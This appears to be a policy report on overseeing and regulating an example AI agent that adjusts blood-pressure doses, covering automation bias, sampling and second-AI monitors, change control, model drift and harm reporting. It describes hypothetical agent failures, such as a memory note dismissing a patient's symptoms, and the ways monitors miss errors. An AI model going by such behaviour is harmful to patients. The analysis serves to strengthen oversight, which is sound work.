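The evidence so far on whether human oversight works is discouraging. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for one group the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

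The trial had no group without AI, so part of that difference is the benefit of good advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) included a baseline without AI when they asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. The clinicians were right 73% of the time at baseline. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. When the researchers added images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model, accuracy was still 9 points below the baseline.

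These results are directly relevant to Article 14. The Pakistani doctors followed bad advice despite having training that would help them understand a system and remain aware of automation bias, and the American clinicians did so despite having an aid to interpretation.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

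Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) found a milder result when they asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their estimates overall. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Participants in all four experiments were told little about how often the AI was wrong, and errors were far more common than they should be in an authorised product. Rare errors may be even harder to catch. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading prescriptions is a different task, but a reviewer of the example agent would be looking for something even rarer, one wrong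 dose in 2,000.

### Where a person helps and where a person makes things worse

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence that human reviewers catch cases AI misses. In a Swedish study of about 55,000 women, Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of reading the same mammograms. AI alone would have found 246 cancers, two radiologists 250, and AI with one radiologist 261. Adding a radiologist to the AI would therefore have found 15 more cancers, but many more women would have been called back for further tests.

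In that study the radiologist read the images independently rather than looking at the AI's answer and approving it. A reviewer who forms an opinion first has something to compare with the AI's answer. For the example agent, a doctor could read the patient's readings and messages and choose a dose before seeing the agent's choice. This would probably catch more errors, but it wouldn't save the practice any time.

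Other studies found that people made poor use of good advice. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors written cases, with or without GPT-4. Doctors with the model scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers wrote the model's prompts carefully and supplied it with a complete case history, so the result is weak evidence of whether the model or a doctor would do better with a real patient. It does show that the final answer can be worse when a doctor decides how to use a model's good answer.

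Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) also found, across 106 experiments from many fields, that a person and an AI system together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform the person when the person was better than the AI, but to underperform the AI when the AI was better. As models improve, human reviewers will probably lower accuracy on more medical tasks.

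Average accuracy is an incomplete measure of human approval, which is also meant to stop an occasional disaster. A reviewer who wrongly rejects ten small dose increases causes ten delays, but may save a life by stopping one dangerous increase. Average accuracy would still count this reviewer as a failure. Evaluations of oversight should therefore weight errors by their consequences, but few do. A meta-analysis that Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite found that 83% of evaluations of agentic AI focused on technical correctness, and only 30% looked at human factors.

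Overseers may also lose the skill they need. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. In examinations without AI, the endoscopists found a precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the fall. But a doctor who has not adjusted a blood-pressure drug for two years is likely to be a worse judge of the agent's adjustments.

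### Four hundred actions a day

Suppose the example agent takes 400 actions a day: 110 dose decisions, consistent with the 40,000 a year in the earlier estimate, and 290 messages and test orders. If a clinician spends 30 seconds approving each one, the review takes

400 × 30 seconds = 12,000 seconds = 3 hours 20 minutes.

The practice bought the product to save time, but a full review would take close to half of every working day. Reviewing only the dose decisions would take 55 minutes.

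In thirty seconds, a clinician can confirm that a dose is below the maximum and that the kidney test is recent, but ordinary code already checks both. The most likely serious error is that the language model misread what a patient wrote, and the clinician has to open the conversation to find it. At two minutes per action, that review takes over 13 hours, which is too long to fit into the practice's day.

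In the earlier example, a reviewer who catches 80% of wrong doses prevents 0.8 injuries a year. Reviewing 40,000 dose decisions at 30 seconds each takes 333 hours, or about 420 hours per injury prevented. A doctor could hold 2,500 ten-minute appointments in those 420 hours. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, preventing one injury takes about 670 hours. Preventing a broken hip or a death is worth a lot of a doctor's time, but the appointments would also have prevented harm.

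Reviewers under such pressure may barely look at each case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. At 1.2 seconds each, a doctor could approve the agent's 400 actions in eight minutes.

### Ways to supervise with less time

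The practice could review fewer actions or have a machine choose which ones to review. The times below are calculated from invented but plausible numbers, including two minutes for each action a clinician reviews.

| Form of supervision | Clinician's time a day | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving only actions that are hard to undo (10 a day) | 20 minutes | Single errors with grave consequences | Small errors that add up, and failures to act |
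| Checking a random sample afterwards (20 a day) | 40 minutes | Faults that affect many patients | Most isolated errors |
| Alarms on dose decisions | About 5 minutes | Dangers that someone foresaw and wrote a rule for | Everything else |
| A second AI system checking all actions | About 16 minutes | Errors that the two systems do not share | Errors that mislead both |

#### Approving only what is hard to undo

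Requiring approval only for certain actions focuses the clinician's attention where a mistake would do the most harm. The practice has to define those actions in advance, for example as any dose increase for a patient over 80 or any dose change after a fall, and use ordinary code to identify them. If the language model decides which actions need approval, an agent that has misunderstood a case will also misjudge whether to ask. A patient whose dose rises by a small, reversible step every month may still never reach the clinician's list, even if each step rests on the same misunderstanding.

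The best evidence for focusing human review on higher-risk cases comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of over 100,000 women. AI scored each mammogram, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. This reduced readings by 44%. Jessie Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported that cancers discovered between screening rounds, which suggest a missed tumour, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than with two radiologists (1.76). A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial does not show that low-risk cases can go without human review.

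#### Sampling

If a faulty update causes errors in 10% of the agent's actions, a daily sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one error on the first day (1 − 0.9²⁰). If it causes errors in 1%, the chance is 18% on the first day and 87% within ten days. These figures assume that the clinician recognises any error in the sample. An isolated wrong dose has a one-in-twenty chance of being sampled, and the patient may have taken the tablets before the clinician reviews it.

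Random sampling is the only one of these forms of oversight that estimates how often the agent is wrong, because alarms and approvals show only a selected part of its work. The sample should include patients for whom the agent did nothing, since otherwise it will miss those the agent should have treated.

#### Alarms

An alarm can detect inaction as well as wrong doses, but its weakness is false alarms. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of wrong doses and wrongly flags 2% of correct ones. Among 2,000 dose decisions with a single error, it will produce about 40 false alarms and at most one correct one. Clinicians learn to ignore such alarms. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, often with good reason, because so many alerts did not matter.

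#### A second AI system

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper raises the question of whether one AI system could supervise another. Basile Njei, a doctor at the Yale School of Medicine, recommends independent "verifier agents" that continually check the models clinics use, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026). A verifier agent can read all 400 conversations in full without getting tired.

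AI has already proved useful for checking clinicians' work. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied a tool from OpenAI and Penda Health that reviewed clinicians' decisions at 15 clinics in Nairobi and alerted them to possible mistakes. Over almost 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. A language model may be less useful for checking another language model, because the two may share mistakes, as with AI graders, while a model and a clinician tend to make different ones.

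Shared errors limit what the second system can achieve. If 30% of the agent's errors would also mislead the checker, and the checker catches 95% of the rest, it catches

0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 67%

of all errors. Even if it caught every one of the rest, it could not exceed 70%. Adding models can even create errors. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research on medical systems built from several agents, in which agents that rarely invented facts alone did so at rates approaching 14% when one agent's output fed the next.

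The maker can reduce the overlap by giving the checker a different and simpler task. The agent conducts the conversation and picks the next step, while the checker reads only the patient's original messages and reports whether they contain a warning symptom. If the two disagree, the dose stays the same and a clinician reviews the case. Someone still has to review the checker's accuracy, and the random sample can also be used for that.

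These forms of oversight miss different things, so a practice could combine them. Under these assumptions, all four together would take about 80 minutes a day, less than half the time the 30-second review would take, and the clinician would read the conversations.

### Whether a person must approve clinical actions

Many professional bodies want AI to support clinicians' judgement, not replace it. Tase Oputu, president of the Royal College of Pharmacy, repeated that position in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the UK government's announcement of the National Commission's recommendations. Njei argues that a person must be in charge, not just "in the loop", acting as the "orchestrator" who understands the team's work and makes the decision.

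The main argument for this view is that software lacks context. Managed Healthcare Executive gives the example of a sepsis algorithm that has no information about a patient's kidney failure and recommends fluids that would kill him. A clinician at the bedside would know about the kidney failure, but one approving 400 items from a screen might not, because the screen shows the same information the software has. The example therefore supports involving a clinician who knows the patient much more strongly than it supports adding an approval step.

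Critics of mandatory approval argue that it can do harm. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, so the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable by suggesting that someone is checking them. Green wants institutions to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol (2025) argue that AI should handle some radiology cases or steps completely and radiologists should handle others, instead of both working on everything.

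The critics are right that a blanket approval rule would be a bad idea. For the example agent, it would take half a clinician's day, mostly on reminders, and would probably catch few of the misread messages that matter. But their alternative only works for systems with a known error rate. IDx-DR has one from a trial with 819 patients, and the example agent has none yet. Until its maker has measured how often it misreads symptoms, having a doctor approve dose changes is worthwhile even if this catches only half of the errors. The approval requirement should end when the evidence no longer supports it, so someone has to record how many errors the reviewers catch and how many correct decisions they overturn.

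#### What the British public wants

The UK public tends to favour human checks on AI in health care. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports a survey of 8,000 people across the UK, carried out in the summer and autumn of 2025. Having a person check an AI tool's output was more important to 70% of respondents, while 30% chose getting test results as quickly as possible. In an experiment within the survey, half of the respondents read that staff would check the AI's decisions, and the other half read that nobody was meant to. Among those who read that staff would check, 50% would be happy for AI to choose their medicine or treatment and 35% would not. Support was much lower without checks, especially for diagnosis and treatment, although the difference was slightly smaller than in 2024.

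People do not want a person in every role. Asked to choose between quick health advice and advice that always comes from a person, 55% preferred the person and 45% preferred speed. Support for AI in patient care was higher among NHS staff (80%) than among the public (54%).

In spring 2026, 78 people discussed regulation in greater depth at workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. Accuracy was their highest priority, according to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*, and they generally expected AI to be at least as good as the relevant clinician. They accepted lighter rules for low-risk uses, as long as robust oversight remained for all of them. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes accuracy and human oversight as essential to public support. The National Commission, which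 heard from more than 12,000 people, lists strong safety standards, meaningful human oversight and openness about when AI is in use.

These findings are a good reason not to quietly remove people from clinical decisions. They don't establish that the public wants a person to approve every action, because "a human checks" could mean reviewing a weekly sample as well as giving prior approval. The two essential conditions can also conflict, since a reviewer sometimes makes a system less accurate. The Health Foundation asked respondents about five trade-offs, including accuracy against explanations and human checks against speed, but not accuracy against human checks.

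## How changes and performance are controlled after approval

Test results apply to one version of a product. The maker of the example agent may edit the agent's instructions every week, and the company that owns the agent's language model may replace the model twice a year. Regulators use change control to decide which changes need outside permission before they are made, and postmarket monitoring to find out how the device performs in use.

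### When a change needs permission

When a maker changes a device already on the market, the FDA generally expects a further application, according to the Congressional Research Service. For a device cleared through the 510(k) route, this requirement covers changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, the maker tests the new version and records in its own files why it did not submit an application. The FDA may see that reasoning only if an inspector asks for it.

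This works tolerably for a product that changes once a year, but a company that improves its software every month has to apply constantly or keep concluding that its changes are minor. A predetermined change control plan avoids this by having the FDA review future changes in advance, together with the tests they will have to pass. Innolitics compares the plan to the programming practice of writing tests before code, except that "you're getting your tests pre-approved". The FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, according to Covington, years before Congress explicitly authorized it to.

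### The three parts of an American plan

FDA (2024) guidance divides a plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an impact assessment. The example agent's maker might want permission to replace the component that identifies symptoms in patients' messages.

The description of a planned change has to be specific enough to test. "Improve the model" would be too vague, but "replace the model that detects eight listed warning symptoms, at most four times a year" might be acceptable. The maker also explains whether staff or the software itself makes the change, and whether every customer gets the same version. The device has to stay within its intended use, so a plan is unlikely to cover a switch from advising doctors to changing doses on its own.

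The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests and the release of the update. The agent's maker might promise to test each new version on sealed messages that clinicians have labelled, and to release it only if it misses no more than 1% of warning symptoms overall and does no worse than the old version for any group of patients. The maker cannot release a version under the plan if it fails these tests. The maker would also explain how it will tell practices about the update and return to the old version if something goes wrong.

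In the impact assessment, the maker compares the device with and without each change, then considers the changes together. A more sensitive symptom detector would catch more dizziness, but it would also hold back more dose increases, leaving some patients with high blood pressure for longer. If another planned change shortens the agent's questions, patients may give less detail, and the new detector may do worse than it did when tested alone.

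Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* points out that a plan saves companies time only if they carry out the changes exactly as written. Any significant change outside the plan needs a new application. A plan is therefore much more useful for improvements the maker can already name than for unexpected changes that a language model's owner may make.

### The European and British rules

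In the EU, the maker must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes, and the notified body decides whether the certificate remains valid. The Medical Device Regulation gives little detail on which software changes are substantial. In its guidance on older devices still sold under the previous directives, the Medical Device Coordination Group counts replacing a user's input with a closed-loop algorithm as a significant change. By that test, removing the doctor's approval step from the example agent would be significant even if the maker changed nothing else.

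From August 2028, the AI Act will also require a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act exempts changes that the maker determined in advance and documented in the original file.

That exemption resembles the American plan but requires less. The maker must describe the changes and the technical means of keeping the system compliant, but does not have to assess the impact of each change separately. The exemption does not affect medical device law, which has no equivalent, so a maker could have a change settled in advance under the AI Act and still need its notified body's approval under the Medical Device Regulation. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would close this gap by letting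 makers agree on plans with notified bodies.

In Great Britain, makers of devices in Class IIa and above must tell an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, about substantial changes. If the example agent were in Class I, its maker could replace the language model and immediately declare the product compliant again without notifying an approved body.

In 2023, the MHRA, the FDA and Canada's regulator agreed on five principles for predetermined change control plans, including that plans should be narrow and based on evidence. The principles don't create a legal route for using such plans. The MHRA's draft guidance on changes to AI devices is due in December 2026, but it won't be binding, so British manufacturers must follow the general rules for now.

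### Three changes to the example agent

#### The maker edits the instructions

Practices complain that the agent is long-winded, so the maker adds an instruction to ask no more than two questions per conversation. The agent now asks about tablets and readings, but not about dizziness.

American and European rules judge a change by its possible effect rather than its size, so editing one line of a language model's instructions could require a new 510(k) in the US and a notified body's approval in the EU. The principle is right, but it is hard to apply because nobody can tell the edit's effect by reading it. In a conventional program, an engineer can trace which functions a change affects and retest those. An instruction to a language model can affect every reply, so the maker has to rerun all the tests after each edit.

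A change control plan probably couldn't cover every edit that passes the full tests, because the FDA wants specific changes and "any new wording" is not specific. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency's August 2026 discussion paper considers a range of options for changes to generative AI, from a note in the maker's own quality records to prior FDA authorisation. A sensible division would let the maker reword reminders without authorisation but require it for any edit that affects how the agent asks about symptoms.

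#### The agent's memory changes its behaviour

A patient reports dizziness three times, and her readings are normal each time. The agent saves a note that she tends to overstate symptoms, and a month later it disregards an important report from her.

If an agent's behavior changes but nobody has changed its software, nothing prompts the maker to check it. Lenz points out that under the FDA's quality rules, design changes trigger verification after release, but generative AI can drift without a design change. The maker could argue that a note the agent writes about one patient is only data, like the glucose history stored in an insulin pump. This argument fails if the agent writes lessons that it applies to all patients, such as "patients stop replying when asked about side effects". The agent is then learning from use, and according to Helsedirektoratet, the FDA had approved no device that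 learns continuously as of November 2024.

The EU's AI Act deals with this case more directly by requiring makers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. The note about the patient is a small example of such a loop.

The maker can prevent most of the problem by limiting what the agent remembers. The agent could store dated facts with their source ("dizzy on 3 March, patient's message") but no opinions about patients, share nothing between patients, and let old notes expire. The maker should also test the agent with six months of accumulated notes, because a fresh copy in a laboratory has none.

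#### The model's owner updates the model

The owner of the language model might replace it, adjust the filter that blocks certain replies, or switch to a cheaper version under the same name. The device maker may learn of the change only when the agent starts to behave differently.

The device maker remains responsible, because the FDA expects it to evaluate the finished device no matter who built its parts. The agency's quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. Under that standard, a maker should, where applicable, have a written agreement that its supplier will announce relevant changes before making them. But a large model company may have little reason to sign such an agreement with a small device maker.

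Innolitics advises makers to negotiate for advance notice of model changes and for version pinning, where the supplier keeps a fixed version available. Pinning only postpones the change, because model companies eventually retire old versions. A maker could instead run a model with publicly available weights on its own servers, where nobody else can alter it. The maker would then have to maintain the model and might have to accept a weaker one.

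If the agent's maker isn't notified of an update, it has to detect the change itself. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough. Suppose the maker tests the agent each night on 800 messages that each contain a warning symptom. If an update makes the agent miss 1% of the symptoms it used to catch, the test will show about eight new misses, which is hard to overlook. If the update makes it miss only 0.1% more, the test will show fewer than one new miss on average, even though the agent would miss ten more warnings in every 10,000 such messages.

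A nightly test also finds the fault only after the update has gone live, and the agent makes about 110 dose decisions a day. The maker could use ordinary code to hold all dose changes each morning until the test has passed. Dose changes for high blood pressure can wait a few hours, so the delay would do patients almost no harm. This protection would be much harder to arrange for an agent that handles emergencies.

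### A master file for foundation models

A company that makes plastic for catheters can already send its confidential formula to the FDA in a device master file. With the company's permission, catheter makers can refer to the file in their applications, which lets FDA reviewers read the formula without disclosing it to the catheter makers.

The FDA is considering a voluntary file for foundation models. According to Innolitics, the file could include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, test results for different groups of patients, and commitments to announce updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves.

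The FDA concedes the main objection, that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are a small market for a company that sells its model to many kinds of customers. Details of the training data could help competitors or people suing over copyright, and a promise to announce updates would limit the company's freedom to make them. Innolitics thinks a file could help a developer stand out by making its customers' FDA reviews easier. That might persuade a developer that wants more business from device makers, but probably not one that already has most of the market.

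Europe relies less on goodwill, because since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them and to keep it up to date. The device maker can read this documentation, whereas only the FDA can read an American master file. If a model often confuses milligrams with micrograms, the maker needs to know that for its hazard analysis. But the Act does not require developers to announce each update in advance.

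For update notices, a contract between the device maker and the model company would work better than a master file, because the device maker needs the notice before the FDA does. A master file is more useful for trade secrets that a model company would never show a customer. To get many model companies to submit one, the FDA would have to offer something in return, such as a shorter review for devices whose model has a complete file.

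### Reporting harm

Once a device is on the market, its maker has to report serious harm to the regulator. The basic duties are similar in the three jurisdictions.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Makers, importers and facilities such as hospitals | Makers | Makers |
| What they report | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | Incidents that led, or might have led, to death or serious deterioration | Much the same as in the EU |
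| Usual deadline | 30 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Urgent cases | 5 working days | 10 days for a death, 2 for a serious public health threat | 10 days and 2 days |

The American reporting duty on facilities covers hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient treatment centres but excludes doctors' offices, which are the example agent's customers. Doctors in those offices may report voluntarily, as may patients. Reports from doctors and patients are also largely voluntary under device law in the EU and Britain, so the maker depends on somebody complaining.

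European and British makers must also actively look for problems, using a surveillance plan and periodically reviewing what they find. Britain's requirements for this have been more detailed since June 2025. The FDA can order a study after launch, as it did for the Control-IQ insulin pump software, but American law has no equally broad duty for every cleared device.

#### How much the reports capture

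Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's public database of adverse events for reports on about 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. They found only 943 reports, nearly all of them about a handful of products. Most of the devices had no reports, but this is weak evidence that they are safe, because image-reading software makes mistakes every day, as its makers' own trials show.

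Existing reports are often uninformative. Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI devices. AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them (25%), and another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. David Lyell and colleagues (2023) learned more from 266 reports on machine-learning devices. In most, the problem lay in the data going into the device, such as a poor image. Mistakes in using a device made up only 7% of the problems but were about four times as likely as other problems to involve harm.

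Some reports also arrive late. Alexander Everhart and colleagues (2025) examined over four million reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA about all kinds of devices. About 71% arrived within the 30-day limit, and 9% took more than six months.

Recalls show where a company has acknowledged a fault. Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Companies do find faults, often early, but recall counts leave out the faults they miss. The EU has no comparable public database of incident reports, so researchers cannot run the same checks there.

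#### Harm that looks like the disease

An agent's most likely serious failure is harder to notice than an insulin pump delivering too much insulin, which makes the patient collapse and leads everyone to suspect the pump. For example, a patient sending an agent a reading might mention that her left hand felt clumsy for ten minutes that morning, which can be the warning sign of a stroke. If the agent only thanks her for the reading and she has a stroke four days later, people may not suspect the agent.

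High blood pressure causes strokes, so her doctors see nothing to explain. They may not know that she wrote to the agent, and she may no longer be able to tell them. For the maker to receive a report, someone has to notice the message, connect it with the stroke and take the trouble to write. If half of such messages come to light, a doctor suspects the agent in a fifth of those cases and reports a fifth of the suspicions, the share that reaches the maker is

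0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2%.

The problem will not show up in statistics either. If 10,000 patients use the agent and 1% of them would have a stroke in any year regardless, about 100 strokes are expected each year. Missed warnings that add five more would bring the total to 105, which is within the normal variation of about ten strokes from year to year. If each of the five extra strokes has a 2% chance of being reported, the maker would hear of one case every ten years on average.

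Near misses would be a richer source of information, but few have to be reported. A US manufacturer has to report a malfunction that harmed no one only if it would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again. If the agent's specification allows it to miss 1% of symptoms, the manufacturer can argue that a single missed symptom is not a malfunction.

Unlike a doctor, who may forget a conversation, the agent keeps a record of every one. The maker could arrange for practices to report every stroke, then have a clinician read the patient's messages from the two weeks before. Reviewing 105 strokes a year at 20 minutes each would take 35 hours. No regulator specifically requires this review, but it would find many of the missed warnings that the reporting system doesn't catch, and it would work just as well for heart attacks and falls.

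### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device in return for stronger monitoring once it is in use, and suggests three kinds of monitoring. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) links the idea to the difficulty of evaluating such devices before sale.

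Repeated benchmarking means running the device through its premarket tests again and comparing the results with the original pass marks. This is good for detecting changes to the model, but it cannot show that the patients have changed, for example because a practice has started using the agent for people much older than those in the test cases.

In sample-based review, independent clinicians read some of the device's real conversations and decisions. They can judge messages that no test writer thought of, but they read only a small share of the total.

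Drift detection looks for changes in the pattern of inputs or outputs without knowing the right answers. If patients send the agent 500 messages a day and it normally finds a warning symptom in 4%, it flags about 20. If the daily number falls to 10, a problem will be fairly obvious within two or three days, but a fall to 18 would take about six weeks to distinguish reliably from chance. Some changes don't indicate a fault. Blood pressure, for example, tends to be higher in winter. Drift detection also can't reveal that the agent has missed the same symptoms since launch, because the pattern hasn't changed.

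The FDA also asks how to divide this work among makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies.

#### The case for the trade

Innolitics has argued since 2024 that makers should do less premarket study and more monitoring after sale. It mainly argues that a premarket study is a snapshot of one version in one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring covers the current version and the actual patients and can catch failures that nobody predicted. It adds that premarket studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything, whereas sales can fund monitoring. Innolitics has an interest in this conclusion because its clients are device makers, but the point about snapshots is sound. If the example agent's model changes twice a year, the version tested in a two-year trial will have been replaced before the trial ends.

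*FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* argues that repeated local monitoring should be central to health AI. The American Hospital Association suggests that detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

#### The case against it

Monitoring does not reduce the number of cases needed to show that an error is rare. To show that the agent meets the target of one wrong dose in 10,000, the maker needs about 30,000 decisions without an error, whether the patients are simulated or real. The agent would make that many decisions in nine months. If its true error rate were one in 1,000, real patients would receive about 30 wrong doses in that time, and if 5% of wrong doses cause harm, as given earlier, one or two patients would be hurt.

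Someone also has to recognise the errors. A clinician who reviews 20 decisions a day would notice an error rate of one in 100 within a week or so, but would need about four years to review 30,000 decisions. Sampling therefore takes much longer to confirm that a device is good than to expose a bad one, which is a reason to rule out high error rates before sale.

Lenz doubts that the FDA would go through with the exchange. The agency has said in guidance on weighing benefits and risks that later data could settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience it has been reluctant to act on this. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers and changes to the quality rules.

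Those powers matter because a maker's incentives change after launch. A company has to produce evidence before it can earn revenue from a product, but once it has the revenue, careful monitoring can only bring it bad news. A company short of money may cut the clinicians' review first.

#### What the comments say

In September 2025, the FDA asked for comments on monitoring AI devices, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It received more than 100. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules.

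Industry and doctors had split similarly over generative AI. AdvaMed, the device makers' association, argues that the FDA's powers before and after sale are already sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wants the agency to update its pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its 2026 comments, asks for postmarket controls that fit a device's intended use and risk.

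Opposing any new duty to monitor is hard to reconcile with asking the FDA to accept less evidence before sale in exchange for better monitoring afterward. Under the existing rules, the FDA would mostly rely on the reports that Babic and Handley found so thin.

The exchange makes sense for questions that can be answered quickly and at little risk through monitoring. For example, cuff readings can show whether the example agent lowers blood pressure in ordinary practices, and a slow start does limited harm. The maker should have to test thoroughly before sale whether the agent recognises the signs of a stroke, because each failure may be irreversible and may go unreported. For the questions left to monitoring, the FDA could set limits in advance, such as a maximum rate of missed symptoms in the clinicians' sample, and require the agent to stop changing doses as soon as it exceeds one.

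## What hospitals must do and who answers for harm

Device law applies mainly to makers. Other frameworks apply to deployers, and these frameworks matter most for agents that are not medical devices. For example, a regulator may never examine a scheduling agent, so the hospital that deploys it may be the only organisation that checks it.

### The Joint Commission's seven elements

In September 2025, the Joint Commission published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of health systems, technology companies and patient groups. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* covers administrative tools as well as clinical ones, so it applies to scheduling agents too. It has seven elements:

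1. Governance: the hospital writes AI policies, puts someone with technical expertise in charge and keeps its board informed.
2. Privacy and transparency: it protects patients' data and, when appropriate, tells them that AI directly affects their care.
3. Data security: it encrypts data, restricts access, audits the access logs and limits what suppliers may do with exported data.
4. Quality monitoring: it asks how the supplier tested the tool and keeps testing it after launch, more often if the tool can "inform or drive" clinical decisions.
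5. Reporting: it treats AI errors like other safety incidents and shares them confidentially with an independent body.
6. Risk and bias: it finds out whether the training data resemble its own patients and looks for bias in its own results.
7. Training: staff learn how to use each tool and what its limits are.

This advice is sensible for software that makes suggestions, but it doesn't cover agents, the tools they may use or how to stop them. The words "inform or drive" match the first two columns of the IMDRF's grid and leave out the third, software that treats. A hospital would presumably monitor the example agent at least as closely as an advisory tool, but it would have to decide for itself to count failed orders or attempts to exceed the protocol. Auditing the access logs helps a little if the agent has its own account, because the logs then show which records it opened, though not why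 it changed a dose.

Reporting is voluntary too. Virginia General Assembly's *AI in Healthcare*, a presentation of policy recommendations, proposes requiring deployers to report serious incidents.

CHAI released more detailed playbooks on 27 May 2026, and they "directly informed" a new Joint Commission certification, according to CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026). The certification is voluntary and assesses how a hospital manages AI; it does not certify products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. It is for hospitals and health systems, so an independent medical practice, the example agent's usual customer, does not qualify. The playbooks' eight headings include managing suppliers and assessing risks, but none is about agents. A map of CHAI's workgroups for 2025/6 includes one on "Agentic AI",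 so guidance may follow.

### The end of the American model card

American hospitals have also received information about AI through the federal certification of electronic health records. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to show users 31 "source attributes", a list often called a model card. These include who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. The developer also has to manage the tool's risks.

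Both requirements end on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, removed them in its HTI-5 rule. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters opposed the change, and some pointed out that the cards' main readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams.

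The commenters have the better argument. A purchasing committee may need the card only once, before it signs, so how often doctors open it during care is a weak measure of its value. The FDA is also a poor substitute for the card when a tool is not a device.

The old rule was already weak for agents, though. It defined a predictive tool as technology that "supports decision-making", according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the developer of a record system had to describe only the tools it supplied itself. The rule would probably not have covered the example agent, which another company sells. But one of the 31 attributes was the tool's intended role in decisions, and the rule listed replacing clinical management as an example of such a role. This was close to the disclosure of autonomy that Aránguiz Dias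 and colleagues want.

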